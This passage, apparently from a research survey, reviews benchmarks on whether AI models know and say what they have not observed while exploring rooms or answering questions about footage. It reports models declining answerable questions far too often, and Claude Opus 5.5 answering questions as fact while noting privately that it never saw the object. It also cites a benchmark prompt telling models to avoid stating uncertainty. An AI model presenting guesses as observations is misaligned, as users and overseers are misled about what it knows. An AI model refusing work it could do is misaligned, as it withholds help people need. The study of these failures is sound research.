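The models may have had less evidence than the script collected, and in the text world the elaborate script does gather more than they do. So the researchers also gave the models text logs from the simple script, again about 9 steps long. With these logs, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 86.7%. When the models explored for themselves, GPT-5.2 scored 72.0% after 11.4 steps and Gemini 81.5% after 13.5. This is the best evidence in the study that the models choose their views badly, although a tidy log may also be easier to follow than the record of a model's own exploration,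 which could explain some of the difference.

Three people explored five scenes in each world. With images they averaged 96.4% after 9.8 steps, far ahead of every model. With text they averaged 86.7%, below the 90.4% that GPT-5.2 scored from the elaborate script's log. With tools such as protractors and compasses, they reached 99.0% in both worlds. The sample is small, but the lead with images is too large for that to matter much.

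The researchers also tried buildings with two and four rooms, and conclude that the gap between passive and active scores widens as buildings grow. Subtracting the scores gives this picture, in percentage points:

| Model and world | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 4 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 7.8 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2, text | 14.5 | 18.4 | 20.5 |
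| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The conclusion holds for three of the four rows. Gemini's gap with text gets smaller.

The gap remains in newer models. *Seeking in Space* found that the best models of late 2026 matched people when following a prepared route, but their performance was still limited by how well they collected views for themselves.

### Did GPT-5.2 explore badly because it lost track?

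In the text world, GPT-5.2's information gain rose quickly, then levelled off and ended below that of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers read through its explorations and found that it tended to head for any new door as soon as it saw one, often before it had finished looking round the room. As a result, it missed objects, and it often stopped exploring while their positions were still uncertain. Gemini more often turned on the spot to scan the room before moving on, much as the simple script does.

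Zhang and colleagues connect this with the marking test. They think GPT-5.2's later steps add little because it is worse at recognizing what it hasn't observed. That is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two models, and the cause could run the other way. GPT-5.2 may have had a harder marking test because it explored less tidily. An agent that finishes each room before leaving it has seen everything in the rooms it visited and nothing in the others, so its unseen areas are simple to report. An agent that rushes through doors leaves a mix of seen and unseen corners, which is harder to remember and to mark on a plan.

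To separate the two explanations, one could give both models the same scripted exploration and then ask them to mark the points. The paper reports only one marking score per model and world, so it doesn't include that comparison.

### Maps that get worse

The models' maps of what they had seen were also unstable. At each step, the researchers checked whether the entry for each previously seen object was at least as accurate as it had been one step earlier. Nothing in the building had moved, but with images, object positions passed this check 56.4% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 62.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. With text, both models passed about 68% of the time.

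The models placed newly seen objects on their maps fairly accurately. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4% for the positions of these objects, but its final maps scored only 42.0%. Spoiled entries don't account for the whole drop, because the final score also falls when objects are missing. A map with 9 of the 12 objects, all in exactly the right place, scores 75%. The score is the same whether the agent never found the missing objects or found them and left them out.

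In another experiment, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects after the model had finished exploring. The model kept its memory of the first visit and had to go back and find what had changed. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored about 98%. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% for moved objects and 14.3% for turned ones, while Gemini scored 82.5% and 23.9%. GPT-5.2 also kept exploring for an average of 6.2 steps after it had seen the last change.

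Zhang and colleagues call the underlying problem belief inertia. For turned objects, they measure how often the model's new entry repeats the old direction. With images, GPT-5.2 did this 68.9% of the time and Gemini 51.1%. For moved objects, they check whether the error in the new entry points back towards the old position, giving it less weight the further the new entry is from the old one. An unbiased model would average about zero. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 34.7% and Gemini 14.4%.

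Both models were bad at telling which way an object faced even when they saw it for the first time, so they may have kept a turned object's old direction because they couldn't see that it had changed. They weren't making a new guess each time, however, since random guesses among four directions would match the old one only about 25% of the time.

Places that change after the agent has seen them are one of the four kinds of gap described earlier. The agent's task in this experiment is to look for changes, so the experiment tests whether a model updates its map when it sees something new, but not whether it would suspect, without being asked, that its information about a room was out of date.

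### Problems with the marking test

The Stanford AI Lab's blog presents the maps and the marking test as a way to ask models "do you actually understand the space?" The marking scores are not enough to answer that question, partly because the value of p is missing.

The model has to label each point either observed or unobserved. It has no way to mark a point near the edge of its view as uncertain, or to indicate that it saw a point from far away. If the researchers asked for a probability for each point instead, they could calculate the AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance whatever p is.

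The model must also place its past views on the plan, which shows its current position but not its earlier positions or the directions it faced. An agent might have an accurate record that it never looked behind the second door and still mark the wrong end of the building. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When the researchers inferred each model's position from its map, GPT-5.2 scored 64.7% with images and Gemini 73.9%, although both nearly always got their facing direction right. The paper concludes that models' tracking of their own position is not a primary bottleneck. But an earlier abstract of the same study, titled *What Lies Beyond the View?*, names errors in tracking the agent's movement as a common failure.

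A model's map may also leave out information the model has. The models answered about 95% of the questions correctly when Zhang and colleagues gave them a correct map, so the map format leaves out little that matters. But asking the models to write their own map before answering lowered their scores slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that a model's internal picture is richer than the map it writes. Models may also write down a mistake and then stick to it when answering. If the researchers are right, a poor marking score could partly reflect trouble with the format, and we would have to look inside the model to find out what information it has.

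The researchers checked whether the quality of the written maps was related to how well models answered questions. Models with better maps of a scene also answered more questions about it correctly, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.65 for images and 0.42 and 0.47 for text. Differences in map quality are therefore associated with 17% to 42% of the variation in scores. The researchers report no such check for the marking test, so any link between its results and how well a model explores or answers is still a guess.

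The test is also easier in one respect than the situation in the flat. The plan includes every room, even those the agent has never entered, and the model learns from the question that some places may be unobserved. An agent in a real home has no such plan, and nobody asks it the question. The test doesn't cover closed drawers and cupboards, because the candidate points are positions on the floor plan.

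The paper gives no human score for the marking test, although the three participants had already explored the same kind of building. People would probably find the test easy.

### Newer models and related tests

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun of the marking test with newer models. The closest follow-up is a benchmark by La Malfa and colleagues, which builds on *Theory of Space* and includes GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it doesn't test whether a model can name what it has missed. Its results suggest that unstable maps are still a problem, since most of the eleven models kept fewer of the objects they had seen when no program stored the map for them, especially in larger buildings. To save money, the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini,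 so these models could probably do better with more reasoning.

Some other studies give the model a map on which the unseen part is already marked. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), a language model moves through a grid of 19 × 21 cells and uncovers a 5 × 5 patch around itself. The simulator updates the map after every move and puts a question mark in each cell the model has not observed. A model that explores well here can use a record of unseen space, but it hasn't had to keep one. The way unseen areas are drawn can also matter. *3DGSNav* (2026), a system that searches for objects, colours them purple because its model mistook black areas for obstacles or drew false conclusions about the lighting.

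*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) used no rooms or furniture. It hid a handwritten digit behind a grey mask and gave the model a small window to move up, down, left or right. The model had enough moves to uncover the whole picture and only had to say which digit it was, or which two digits in the harder version. Current models recognize such digits almost perfectly when they see them whole, but the ten models in the study did much worse when they had to piece them together. They often answered before seeing everything and often stuck to a wrong first guess after seeing evidence against it, which resembles belief inertia.

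Toh and colleagues also had a program combine the glimpses into one picture for the model. The model sometimes did worse when it saw the unfinished picture after every move than when it got the picture only after it had finished exploring. The researchers suspect that seeing an incomplete picture repeatedly confuses the model. If so, a map with blank areas may not help a model that doesn't recognize the blanks as places it hasn't seen.

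The digit world would be a good place to repeat the marking test. Each view shows where the window is on the canvas, so the model could much more easily work out where it had looked. The program tracks exactly which parts it has uncovered, so p would be known at every step.

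## Do models hold back when the evidence is hidden or was never recorded?

In a simpler kind of test, the model answers questions about a photograph or recording without moving around. It should decline the questions that the material can't answer. In one such test, set in homes, the best model of 2025 declined 43% of these questions, while people declined 91%. On a similar test, models of late 2026 declined 78% to 86% when the instructions offered that option, but less than half when they didn't.

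### Five reasons to decline

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, built a test called AbstainEQA. EQA stands for embodied question answering, in which a model answers questions about a place by moving through it or by using a recording of such movement. The wet bathroom floor is the paper's opening example, in which a robot that has never been in the bathroom tells an elderly user that the floor is dry.

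The researchers first looked at how often people ask a robot something it can't answer. They showed 50 people recordings of homes and collected 500 questions. Annotators tried to answer each question from the recording and found that 32.4% had no reliable answer.

Annotators wrote 1,636 test questions that call for abstention and paired them with 1,636 answerable ones from an older benchmark. The questions that call for abstention fall into five categories. The table gives the recall, the percentage of these questions that the model or person declined.

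| Category | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | What is the bedroom's floor area? | 86.3 | 51.9 | 99.1 |
| Actionability limitation | What is inside the closed box? | 60.9 | 25.1 | 98.7 |
| False presupposition | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is none.) | 39.7 | 13.2 | 94.2 |
| Preference dependence | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1 | 13.4 | 75.2 |
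| Referential underspecification | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.4 | 3.7 | 88.6 |
| All | | 42.8 | 22.2 | 91.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best of the six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined to answer, with a recall of 1%. GPT-4o classified each response as an answer or an abstention, counting hedged guesses such as "most likely red" as answers, and matched human labels 92% of the time.

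In a smaller part of the study, an agent moved through the home on its own. When the question had no answer, the agent reached its target less often (61% of the time, compared with 77% for answerable questions) and processed more images (51 on average, compared with 36).

### How much of this concerns unseen places?

Only a small part does. A robot that had seen the whole home would still not know whether the painting is beautiful or which white cabinet the user meant. Models did worst in these two categories, which lowers the overall figure.

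The closed box does hide part of the scene. The "information unavailable" category covers more than unseen parts of a scene. Its examples include the floor area of a bedroom that may be in full view, and who put a vase on a table before the recording began. One of the study's prompts also lists hidden or out-of-view objects under this heading, but the published scores don't separate them from the rest. Annotators wrote their questions after watching the recording, so most questions are probably about things the camera had shown. No category covers rooms the camera never entered, such as the bathroom.

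The 43% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model notices that it hasn't seen a place. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 74% in the two categories that come closest to testing this, but a model could have declined many of those questions without paying attention to the recording.

### Learning the wording instead of the footage

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decline questions it should not answer. Its recall rose from 27% to 83%, and its accuracy in deciding whether to answer rose from 60% to 87%. When they repeated the training with random frames instead of the right ones, accuracy was 86%, and with no frames it was 87%. A simple classifier that used only the words in the question also reached 86%.

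The fine-tuned models had evidently learned which questions sound unanswerable. Many of those questions contained telltale words such as "who" and "design". When Wu and colleagues asked about the shape of "the mirror", the fine-tuned model gave the same reply whether the home had one mirror or several. Such a model would be no help with the bathroom, because "Is the bathroom floor wet?" is worded the same whether or not the robot has been in there.

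Other benchmarks resemble AbstainEQA in this respect. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a small network to predict from a question's text alone whether it could be answered from the image. On MM-UPD, an older benchmark, the network was right 90% of the time. On one part of another benchmark, TUBench, the image alone was enough to predict answerability with over 99% accuracy, because the makers had produced the unanswerable questions by blanking out cells in tables.

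He and Chen then made a benchmark of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs and removed the questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. A text-only network scored 48% on it, which is about chance. When asked only to answer the questions, eight open models declined 11% of the unanswerable ones and three closed models declined 16%. When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly classified 78% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 95%. But the models also rejected too many answerable questions, and the share that the closed models treated as answerable fell from 98% to 68%.

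### Hiding an object behind furniture

To rule out clues in the wording, researchers can ask the same question with the evidence in view and with it hidden. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do this in SpatialUncertain, the test discussed in the second section. A program furnishes simulated rooms to make 240 scenes, picks a target object that is the only one of its kind in each scene, and puts a piece of furniture between the target and the camera. Suppose the target is a lamp that fills 4,000 pixels when nothing is in front of it. If 1,000 remain in view, its visibility ratio is 0.25 and it is partly hidden. If 150 remain, the ratio is 0.0375, below the 5% threshold from the first section, so the lamp counts as fully hidden. People usually can't identify an object below that threshold, but the cut-off is still slightly arbitrary. A sliver of 4% might show which side of the sofa the lamp is on,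 and the test would then mark a correct "left" as a mistake.

The questions are about the target's visibility, position, depth or size. When the target is fully hidden, only the visibility question has a definite answer. For partly hidden targets, human reviewers kept only the questions they could reliably answer from the picture.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
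|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 1% |
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% | |

The last column, which is not in the paper, follows from the paper's precision and recall figures and the 22% share of unanswerable questions. GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, declined the most hidden cases, in large part because it declined a lot of questions in general.

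Models often answered even though they could tell that the target was out of sight. They tended to decline to answer more often as less of the target remained in view, but the effect was weak and varied a lot between models. *VB* (2026), a benchmark of single photographs, tests whether models make a related mistake, confusing objects that are visible with objects that are merely present.

The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to be why models answer when the evidence is hidden. On a sample of the fully hidden cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 56.0% with answer options and 56.7% without them. It declined only 49.3% when given no picture, so it answered about half of these questions without seeing the room.

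Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B helped here. On scenes it had not trained on, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 69.3% to 94.7%, and its accuracy on answerable questions from 53.1% to 74.6%. This is stronger evidence than the gains on AbstainEQA, because the same kinds of spatial question occur both with the target in view and with it hidden. However, the training and test pictures came from the same simulator, so the model may have partly learned to spot a large piece of furniture in an odd position.

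In the perspective half of SpatialUncertain, where the smaller of two objects can look larger, GPT-5.4 judged by apparent size in 61% of cases. With photographs of real objects, GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers for 30 of 35 pairs when the camera moved from one object to the other. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B no longer judged by apparent size, but it declined to answer 86% of the questions and got only 14% right. The evidence in these pictures is misleading rather than missing, so the results are of little help in judging how models handle unseen space.

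### Is it enough to decline more often?

Someone who cares mainly about safety might simply tell the robot to decline whenever it is in doubt, and accept some unnecessary "I don't know" answers.

Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AbstainEQA, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. When they told the model that a question might require abstention, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. These figures mean that it also declined 58% of the answerable questions, up from 9%. With or without the prompt, it chose correctly between answering and declining only about 60% of the time, so the prompt made it decline more often without making it better at telling when to. The agent that moved through homes itself got a more detailed prompt, and its scores imply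 that it declined 183 of the 184 unanswerable questions and all 184 answerable ones.

The usual summary score, F1, hides the problem of models declining too many answerable questions. Declining every question here would earn an F1 of 0.667. *Semantic Flip* (2026) tried the same two prompts on a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with 380 of the questions. The F1 was 0.675 with the short prompt and 0.674 with the detailed one, hardly better than declining everything, and the model declined 76% and 87% of the answerable questions, respectively. When the researchers added an instruction to think step by step, the model declined too rarely, rejecting only 20% of the unanswerable questions.

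*Semantic Flip* also proposes a remedy, a small separate network that decides whether the main model should answer. It trains on ordinary questions, on rewritten questions that the footage can't answer, and on footage from which a program has erased the object the question asks about. This raised F1 to 0.711, but the system declined 48% of the answerable questions along with 82% of the unanswerable ones. Few people would accept a robot that declines so many questions it could answer. The erased footage may also be a poor stand-in for unseen space, because it still shows the rest of the room, whereas a robot has no footage of a room it hasn't entered.

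Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In 1,000 questions with the same mix as in SpatialUncertain, the earlier prompt that made GPT-5-mini check visibility first leads to 48 fewer invented answers and 90 fewer right ones. If the lost right answers became abstentions, the prompt is worth using when an invented answer does at least about twice as much harm as a missing one. An invented answer about a wet bathroom floor easily does that much harm when the user is elderly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same prompt prevented 7 invented answers per 1,000 questions and lost 50 right ones, so an invented answer would have to be about seven times as harmful as a missing one.

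Even where caution helps, an agent that declines to answer indiscriminately is little use for finding gaps in what it has seen. If it says "I can't tell" about both the living room it has inspected and the bedroom it hasn't, neither the agent nor its owner can use those answers to decide which room to inspect next.

Training a model to decline questions can also make it lose correct answers, especially ones it has just learned. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) followed questions through two rounds of training. After the first, a model could answer 57 questions that it had previously got wrong. Ordinary abstention training then made it lose 34 of these (60%), compared with 2% of the 4,850 questions that it had answered correctly both before and after the first round. With ReFrain, a method designed to limit such losses, the model lost 2 of the 57.

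The trade-off is not inevitable. Gemini 3.0 Flash declined somewhat fewer of the hidden cases than GPT-4o (51% against 64%), but it got far more of the answerable questions right and declined only 9% of them unnecessarily. A model that is better at telling the two kinds of question apart loses fewer correct answers by being careful.

### Models of late 2026

The models in AbstainEQA date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest in SpatialUncertain is GPT-5.4, from early 2026. No one seems to have published results from either test for the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and eight open models on 1,721 questions about short videos of everyday activities. Many of the videos are first-person recordings.

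Their test, ClueProbe, has a category between answerable and unanswerable. In one video, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next. The video doesn't show the next step, but the finished flooring is a good clue. The researchers call such questions guessable and expect a hedged answer, such as "probably new flooring". They asked every question twice, once with a request for a brief answer based only on the video, and once with instructions that allowed an answer, a hedged guess or a refusal.

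| | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, declined (plain request) | 47.9% | 39.4% |
| Unanswerable, declined (three options) | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Out of frame or blocked from view, declined (three options) | 84.1% | 91.9% |
| Answerable, declined (three options) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Guessable, declined (three options) | 19.6% | 34.8% |
| Guessable, correct hedged guess (three options) | 49.8% | 24.3% |

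These models hardly ever declined a question that the video answered, so the old trade-off has almost disappeared for clear cases. When they had three options, their accuracy on answerable questions fell from 97.7% to 92.4% for GPT-6.1 Terra and from 96.7% to 95.7% for Gemini, mostly because they hedged when the video supported a definite answer.

Caution now makes answers worse mainly on the guessable questions. This matters for unseen space, where an agent often has clues but no direct view. "Probably in the bedroom, but I haven't looked there" is more useful to the owner of the flat than a refusal. With the plain request, models made the opposite mistake and presented their guesses as facts. GPT-6.1 Terra gave a correct hedged guess for 3.3% of the guessable questions and Gemini for 2.1%, although the content of their answers was right for more than 80%.

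Both models answered more than half of the unanswerable questions when given the plain request, which is closer to how people talk to a robot. They were better at noticing a problem with the video itself. In a smaller sample, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions when the researchers replaced the video with a blank one, but only 40% of the unanswerable questions about a normal video. For Gemini, the figures were 43% and 27%. With no video at all, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 5% of the unanswerable questions. So tests that blank out an image, like the black images in some of the calibration work described earlier, can make a model look better at noticing gaps than it would be in a real home.

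Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found that training a model to decline unanswerable questions can make it decline too many others, depending on how it learns to respond when evidence is incomplete. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 questions in two ways. One version learned to decline whenever the video didn't establish the answer. It declined 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 92% of the guessable ones and 16% of the answerable ones, up from 3%. The other learned to give a hedged guess and the clue behind it for the 147 guessable examples. It still declined 87% of the unanswerable questions, declined only 2% of the answerable ones, and raised its share of correct hedged guesses from 1.6% to 40.4%. The gain also appeared on first-person videos, although all the training videos were third-person.

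### Beyond the edge of the recording

A model can see a cupboard that blocks its view and tell that something may be behind it, but a room that nobody filmed may leave no such sign. In the synthetic physics videos of *TRAPSBench* (2026), models declined to answer 27.0% of the questions, without being prompted to, when a visible obstacle hid the event, such as a tunnel that two balls rolled into. They declined only 4.9% in the other scenarios, where no obstacle was in view.

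*Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests unseen places more directly. Its benchmark, UNICORNS, uses 3D scans of real rooms and includes 196 test questions about space beyond the scan and another 196 about the insides of closed containers. A response fails if it contains any claim that the scan doesn't support. For example, one model correctly answered that it could see only the scanned room, but added that there was no building next door, which the scan couldn't show.

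Without extra training, six models built for 3D scans passed only 0.5% to 19.4% of the questions about space beyond the scan and 2.0% to 42.4% of those about closed containers. After training on 1,650 examples, one of the six, SceneCOT, rose from 19.4% to 89.3% on space beyond the scan, but only from 35.2% to 46.4% on containers. With the full set of 8,251 examples, it reached 85.2% on containers. All six are specialized research systems, so their scores don't show how GPT-6.1 Terra would do.

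SceneCOT may have learned these answers from the wording, as the models did in AbstainEQA, since the wording of a question about the building next door is enough to show that the scan can't answer it. When Zhao and colleagues tested their best system without the scans, its average score over all eight categories of difficult question fell from 75.1% to 33.2%, so it was using the scans for at least some questions. But they give no separate figures for the two categories that matter here, and the system could have kept its full scores on both and still averaged 33.2%.

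In another experiment, they removed every part of the scan that a virtual camera would not have seen and redetermined the correct response to each question. The same question could then be answerable from the full scan but not from the partial one, as a test of the bathroom floor requires. The best system's overall score fell from 77.2% to 55.2%. The published results don't show how often it declined the questions that had become unanswerable.

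Recognizing that evidence is missing from first-person video can still be very hard for models. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026) tests whether they can tell which objects might get in the way of a person wearing a camera. For 72 of its questions, the right response is that the evidence is insufficient, for instance because an object has left the view. Nine of the 14 model configurations got none of these right, and the best got eight.

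## When models explore for themselves, do they know and say what they missed?

A model that explores for itself sometimes notes that it has missed something and answers anyway. In a test from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 noted in 37% of its searches that it had never seen an object, but still answered the question. GPT-6.1 Terra answered far more often that it couldn't tell, but often did so for objects it had seen earlier and no longer had images of.

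Both results come from ActSpace-Bench, the benchmark introduced in *Seeking in Space*. In the previous section's tests, someone else chose what the camera showed. Here the model decides where to go, which partly determines what it has not seen.

### Searching a room with some of the views removed

The researchers started from scans of 72 real indoor scenes. Each scan includes many photographs with known camera positions, which a program links into a network. A model moves through a scene by requesting the next photograph, either about 0.3 metres forward, backward, left or right, or after a turn of about 45 degrees. In each of the 234 episodes, the model gets three to five questions at once and starts at a photograph that shows few of the objects it needs to answer them. The 994 questions include how many metres apart two objects are, which object is closest to a third, and in which direction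 something lies from the starting position.

The model can take up to 40 steps and may stop sooner. Its context holds the start photograph, the eight latest ones, and a written log of its moves and positions. At the end it answers all the questions together. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "cannot determine" if there is not enough information.

For 64 questions, the only correct reply is that the answer cannot be determined. For each one, the researchers picked an object and removed every photograph that showed it, even partly. In one kitchen, they withheld all 11 views of a sofa in the adjoining living room and asked where the sofa was. GPT-6.1 Terra turned full circle, looked through the archway towards the other room, used all 40 steps and found no sofa in any of its 35 photographs. It replied that it could not determine the answer.

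These questions use the same templates as the answerable ones, so a model can't learn to identify unanswerable questions by their wording, as the fine-tuned models did with AbstainEQA. The model also can't distinguish a removed object from one it failed to find.

The main results exclude seven episodes in which no 40-step route could reach all the evidence. That leaves 962 questions, 63 of them unanswerable. The table shows the six proprietary models among the 23 that the researchers tested.

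| | Total score | Answerable questions attempted | Score on those attempts | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 100% | 79.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7% | 87.4% | 81.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2% | 95.3% | 67.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1% | 60.8% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2% | 79.2% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 44.4% |
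| People | 82.5% | 98.4% | 83.9% | 81.8% |

The human figures are only a rough guide. Expert annotators answered 196 of the questions from photographs chosen to contain the evidence, so they did not explore. Their sample included 11 unanswerable questions, of which they rejected nine (81.8%).

### Declining for the right reason

A model that replied "cannot determine" to everything would reject 100% of the unanswerable questions. A better test is to compare, on answerable questions, how often a model declines when the evidence is in view and how often it declines when it never found the evidence. A model that keeps track of what it has seen should decline only in the second case.

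GPT-6.1 Terra came closest to this. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku declined to answer only 32% to 42% of the questions for which they had not found the evidence, and Claude Opus and Sonnet hardly ever declined.

The rejection rate can be misleading. GLM-4.6V, a small open model, rejected 60.3% of the unanswerable questions, almost twice as many as Sol. But it also declined about 30% of the answerable ones, whether it had the evidence in view or had never found it. Two other open models, Kimi-VL and Cambrian-S, declined more often when they had the evidence in view than when they had never found it.

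The researchers also gave Terra and Haiku the start photograph alone and let them abstain. Terra attempted 1.4% of the answerable questions and Haiku 6.8%. So Haiku declines nearly every question when it has only the photograph, but after exploring the scene it answers more than half of the questions whose evidence it never found. In some of these cases it may have seen part of the evidence, such as one of two objects. Even so, this pattern resembles how language models abstain less once they have documents to read.

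### Guesses that the model calls guesses

Opus attempted every answerable question and rejected none of the unanswerable ones. Losing track of what it had seen does not fully explain this. The models could attach a short, unscored note to each reply, and in 37.4% of its episodes Opus noted that it had never seen an object but answered anyway. One note read "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses".

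In those episodes, Opus had a record of the gap and described it in a note. A person who read the note would know that the answer to question 2 was a guess, but a robot's software that used only that answer would treat it as an observation. Whether Opus "says" what it missed therefore depends on which part of its output someone reads.

The 37.4% is a share of episodes, each with several questions, so it is not the share of answers that were knowing guesses. It also doesn't measure how often Opus missed an object without noting it.

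Better exploration would not have fixed the problem. When the researchers showed Opus the photographs along a route that revealed everything except the removed object, it still rejected only 9 of the 63 unanswerable questions.

### Why guessing raises the score

The total score S combines the other three columns of the table:

S = (1 − u) × AR × Sel + u × Rej

Here u is the share of unanswerable questions, which is 63/962, or 0.0655. AR is the share of answerable questions that the model attempts, Sel is its score on those attempts, and Rej is the share of unanswerable questions that it rejects. (Distance estimates earn partial credit, which falls to zero once the error reaches half the true distance.) For Opus and Terra, this gives:

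Opus: 0.9345 × 1.000 × 0.792 + 0.0655 × 0 = 0.740

Terra: 0.9345 × 0.608 × 0.871 + 0.0655 × 0.841 = 0.495 + 0.055 = 0.550

Terra's published score is 55.1%; the difference is due to rounding. Terra was more accurate than Opus on the questions it attempted and far better at rejecting unanswerable ones, but it finished 19 points behind. Perfect rejection would have added only 6.5 points to Opus's score, while Terra got no points for the 39% of answerable questions it declined. Random guesses earn 28% on answerable questions, so guessing on the questions it declined would have given Terra about 10 more points. Even if it had also answered every unanswerable question and lost its 5.5 points for rejections, it would have scored nearly 60%.

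*Seeking in Space* therefore calls Opus's strategy rational under the total score. Guessing does score better than declining too often, but a model with a reliable record of how thoroughly it has searched could score higher still by declining when a thorough search finds nothing. On a question about an object's direction with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time if the question is answerable, so declining is better only when the chance that it is unanswerable exceeds 20% (0.20 × 1 = 0.80 × 0.25). Of the questions about directions from the starting position, 28 of 209, or 13%, are unanswerable, so a model that has not looked around should guess. If the model then finds nothing in a search that would detect an existing object four times out of five, the chance that the question is unanswerable rises to about 44%, and the model should decline.

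In the prompt, the researchers instructed Opus to reply "cannot determine" when the information was insufficient, but didn't explain how they would combine the scores. So its guessing is more likely a habit from training than a strategy chosen for this test.

The ranking would change if wrong answers lost enough points. Opus was wrong on about 26% of all questions and Terra on 8%, counting partial credit as a mix of right and wrong. The two models would tie if each wrong answer lost about 1.1 times as many points as a right answer earned, and Terra would rank higher with any heavier penalty.

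### Tests that give no credit for admitting a gap

In older benchmarks for exploring agents, a model has even less to gain by saying that it hasn't seen something. *Beyond the Destination* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EXPRESS-Bench, which has 2,044 questions about scanned homes. The answering prompt has the model guess when the image doesn't contain enough information, and includes the instruction "Avoid stating uncertainty about answering a question." In one of the prompt's examples, the model can't tell whether a door is open or closed and picks "open" at random. The results therefore can't show whether a model would otherwise have reported that it hadn't seen enough to answer.

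The results show how well a model can score without looking. A judge model marks each answer from 1 to 5. It then multiplies the mark by 0 if the agent's last image doesn't show the object in question, by 0.5 if the image shows it but the answer describes it wrongly, and by 1 if the description fits. The best exploring agent scored 64.0% without this multiplier and 40.6% with it. A language model given no images scored 59.2% without the multiplier. Because the lowest mark is 1 out of 5, scores without the multiplier start at 20% and are not percentages of correct answers. The check is a little harsh, because an agent that saw the object and then turned away also gets zero.

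*EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A simple exploring agent scored 40.1% without the multiplier and 19.5% with it. The same model scored 53.8% when it answered from the question alone, so exploring lowered its score. Irrelevant views may have misled it, or it may have said that it couldn't see the object and received a low mark for that. *EviSeek* also used a second benchmark, ESI-Bench, and counted abstentions there as wrong.

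The agent in *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) never reached its target in 200 episodes. It still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, within 0.1 points of the same model's score without images. When the researchers replayed a reference route that passed the evidence, accuracy rose to 57.4%, so most of the correct answers did not depend on seeing anything.

*E3VS-Bench* (Sakamoto, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) tried to rule out such answers by removing questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without images or from the starting view. In the remaining 2,014 episodes, the camera starts pointed at an object, but the needed detail is out of sight, like the label on the far side of an egg carton. The judge gives the lowest mark to a correct answer if the final image doesn't show the evidence. It gives the same mark to replies such as "cannot find", so an honest admission scores no higher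 than a lucky guess.

On this five-point scale, random movement scored 2.28, the best model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) 2.79 and people 3.53. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers for all the models from their final images, so the scores mostly reflect where each model chose to stop rather than what it would have said about a gap. The judge's marks correlated only moderately with human marks (0.54).

### Never seen, or no longer in context

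Terra had already found the evidence for many of the ActSpace-Bench questions it declined to answer. Its context held only eight recent photographs, and when the evidence for a question had dropped out, it declined 71.1% of the time. It scored 89.3% on the ones it did attempt, so it was not misremembering. Its overall score was 77.6% on questions whose evidence was still in context and 25.8% on questions whose evidence had dropped out. Opus, with the same limit, fell only from 87.2% to 83.2%.

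The first section described how the researchers asked models for the position of each object after exploring. Adding the objects that the models had never seen gives this comparison:

| | Terra: objects | Terra: gave a position | Haiku: objects | Haiku: gave a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, image still in context | 736 | 91.4% | 633 | 90.8% |
| Seen, image dropped | 171 | 14.6% | 36 | 47.2% |
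| Never seen | 82 | 18.3% | 320 | 29.7% |

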